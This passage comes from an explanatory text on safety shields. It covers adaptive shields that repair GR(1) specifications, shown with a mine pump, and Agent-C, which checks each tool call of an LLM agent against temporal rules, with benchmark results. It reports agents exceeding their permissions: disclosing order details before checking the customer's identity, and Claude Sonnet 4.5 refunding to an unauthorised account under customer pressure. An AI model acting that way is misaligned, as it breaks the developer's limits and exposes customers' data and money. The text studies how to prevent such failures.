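| Gaussian-process shield | A backup controller and a region it never leaves | Once the models are well calibrated |

Every guarantee that holds from the first step relies on information that someone obtained before the agent started, so a shield with no more information than the robot doesn't help with the Heaven or Hell problem.

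### When the designer's assumptions fail

Even a good model can become outdated. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) studies shields that revise their own specifications. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system provides these guarantees". The assumptions and guarantees may both include rules that apply at every step and goals to be achieved infinitely often. An algorithm can construct a shield from a GR(1) formula in polynomial time, whereas full LTL can require doubly exponential time.

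One of their examples is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water is high, and must be off after methane is present, because it could cause an explosion:

G(highwater → X pump) and G(methane → X ¬pump).

The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the pump would have to be both on and off at the next step, and the original shield has no defined response.

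The new system monitors the assumptions and pauses the agent when one of them fails. A program that learns logical rules from examples then weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. A second program checks whether the system can still provide its guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If it can't, the second program produces a strategy the environment could use to make the system break its guarantees, and the first program uses that strategy to weaken the guarantees too. The system then builds a new shield. In the mine, one possible repair would require the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane.

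Georgescu and colleagues report that agents with the adaptive shield earned close to the best possible reward and complied fully with the logical rules, both in the mine and in Seaquest. But if a repair weakens a guarantee, full compliance afterwards means compliance with a weaker rule. After the rules for the mine were repaired, for example, it could flood while methane was present. The new rules are readable, so an engineer can see which guarantees the repair weakened.

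These shields can only partly enforce a constraint such as GF home. They block any action after which the agent could no longer guarantee returning home infinitely often, such as going through a one-way door into a workshop. But they don't make the agent go home, because a robot that stays in the passage forever never takes a blocked action.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Rules about the order of actions also apply to software agents. In customer service, an agent based on a large language model may look up orders and issue refunds by calling software tools. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who asks to return a camera and gives an order number. An agent with an existing safety system looked up the order and disclosed its details without first checking the customer's identity. The lookup is harmless after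 a successful identity check, so the rule has to refer to earlier events.

Their system, Agent-C, lets a developer write such rules in a small language with terms such as "before" and "after". The rule for looking up an order requires an earlier successful identity check, and the person identified must own the order. Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic, which, unlike LTL, can directly compare details such as the customer's identity and the owner of the order. Before each tool call, an automatic solver checks whether the call would break a rule, given the history. If it would, the language model has to generate a different call. Agent-C can intervene while an openly available model is still writing the call, but it has to request a whole new call from a commercial model.

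Kamath and colleagues tested the system on simulated retail and airline tasks, using two of the leading commercial models of the time:

| Model | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 alone | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

Without protection, openly available models followed the rules in only 38% of cases on average. Two earlier safety systems raised this to 74% and 82%, and Agent-C raised it to 100%. Task completion also rose, partly because a task counts as completed only if the agent followed the rules. Still, blocking calls did not stop the agents from doing their work.

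Agent-C can enforce its rules from the first call without a model of the environment or any training. The rules restrict only the agent's own calls, and the agent can always avoid breaking a "before" rule by not making the call. The robot in the home room can likewise avoid a violation by waiting, but the robot on the smooth slope will slide into the pit whatever it does.

An agent can comply perfectly with the developer's written rules and still make a mistake they don't cover. One rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke this rule when a simulated customer insisted on a different account, although the instructions stated it explicitly. Agent-C blocked the refund. But if the customer had paid for two orders with the same card, refunding the wrong order to that card would still satisfy the rule.
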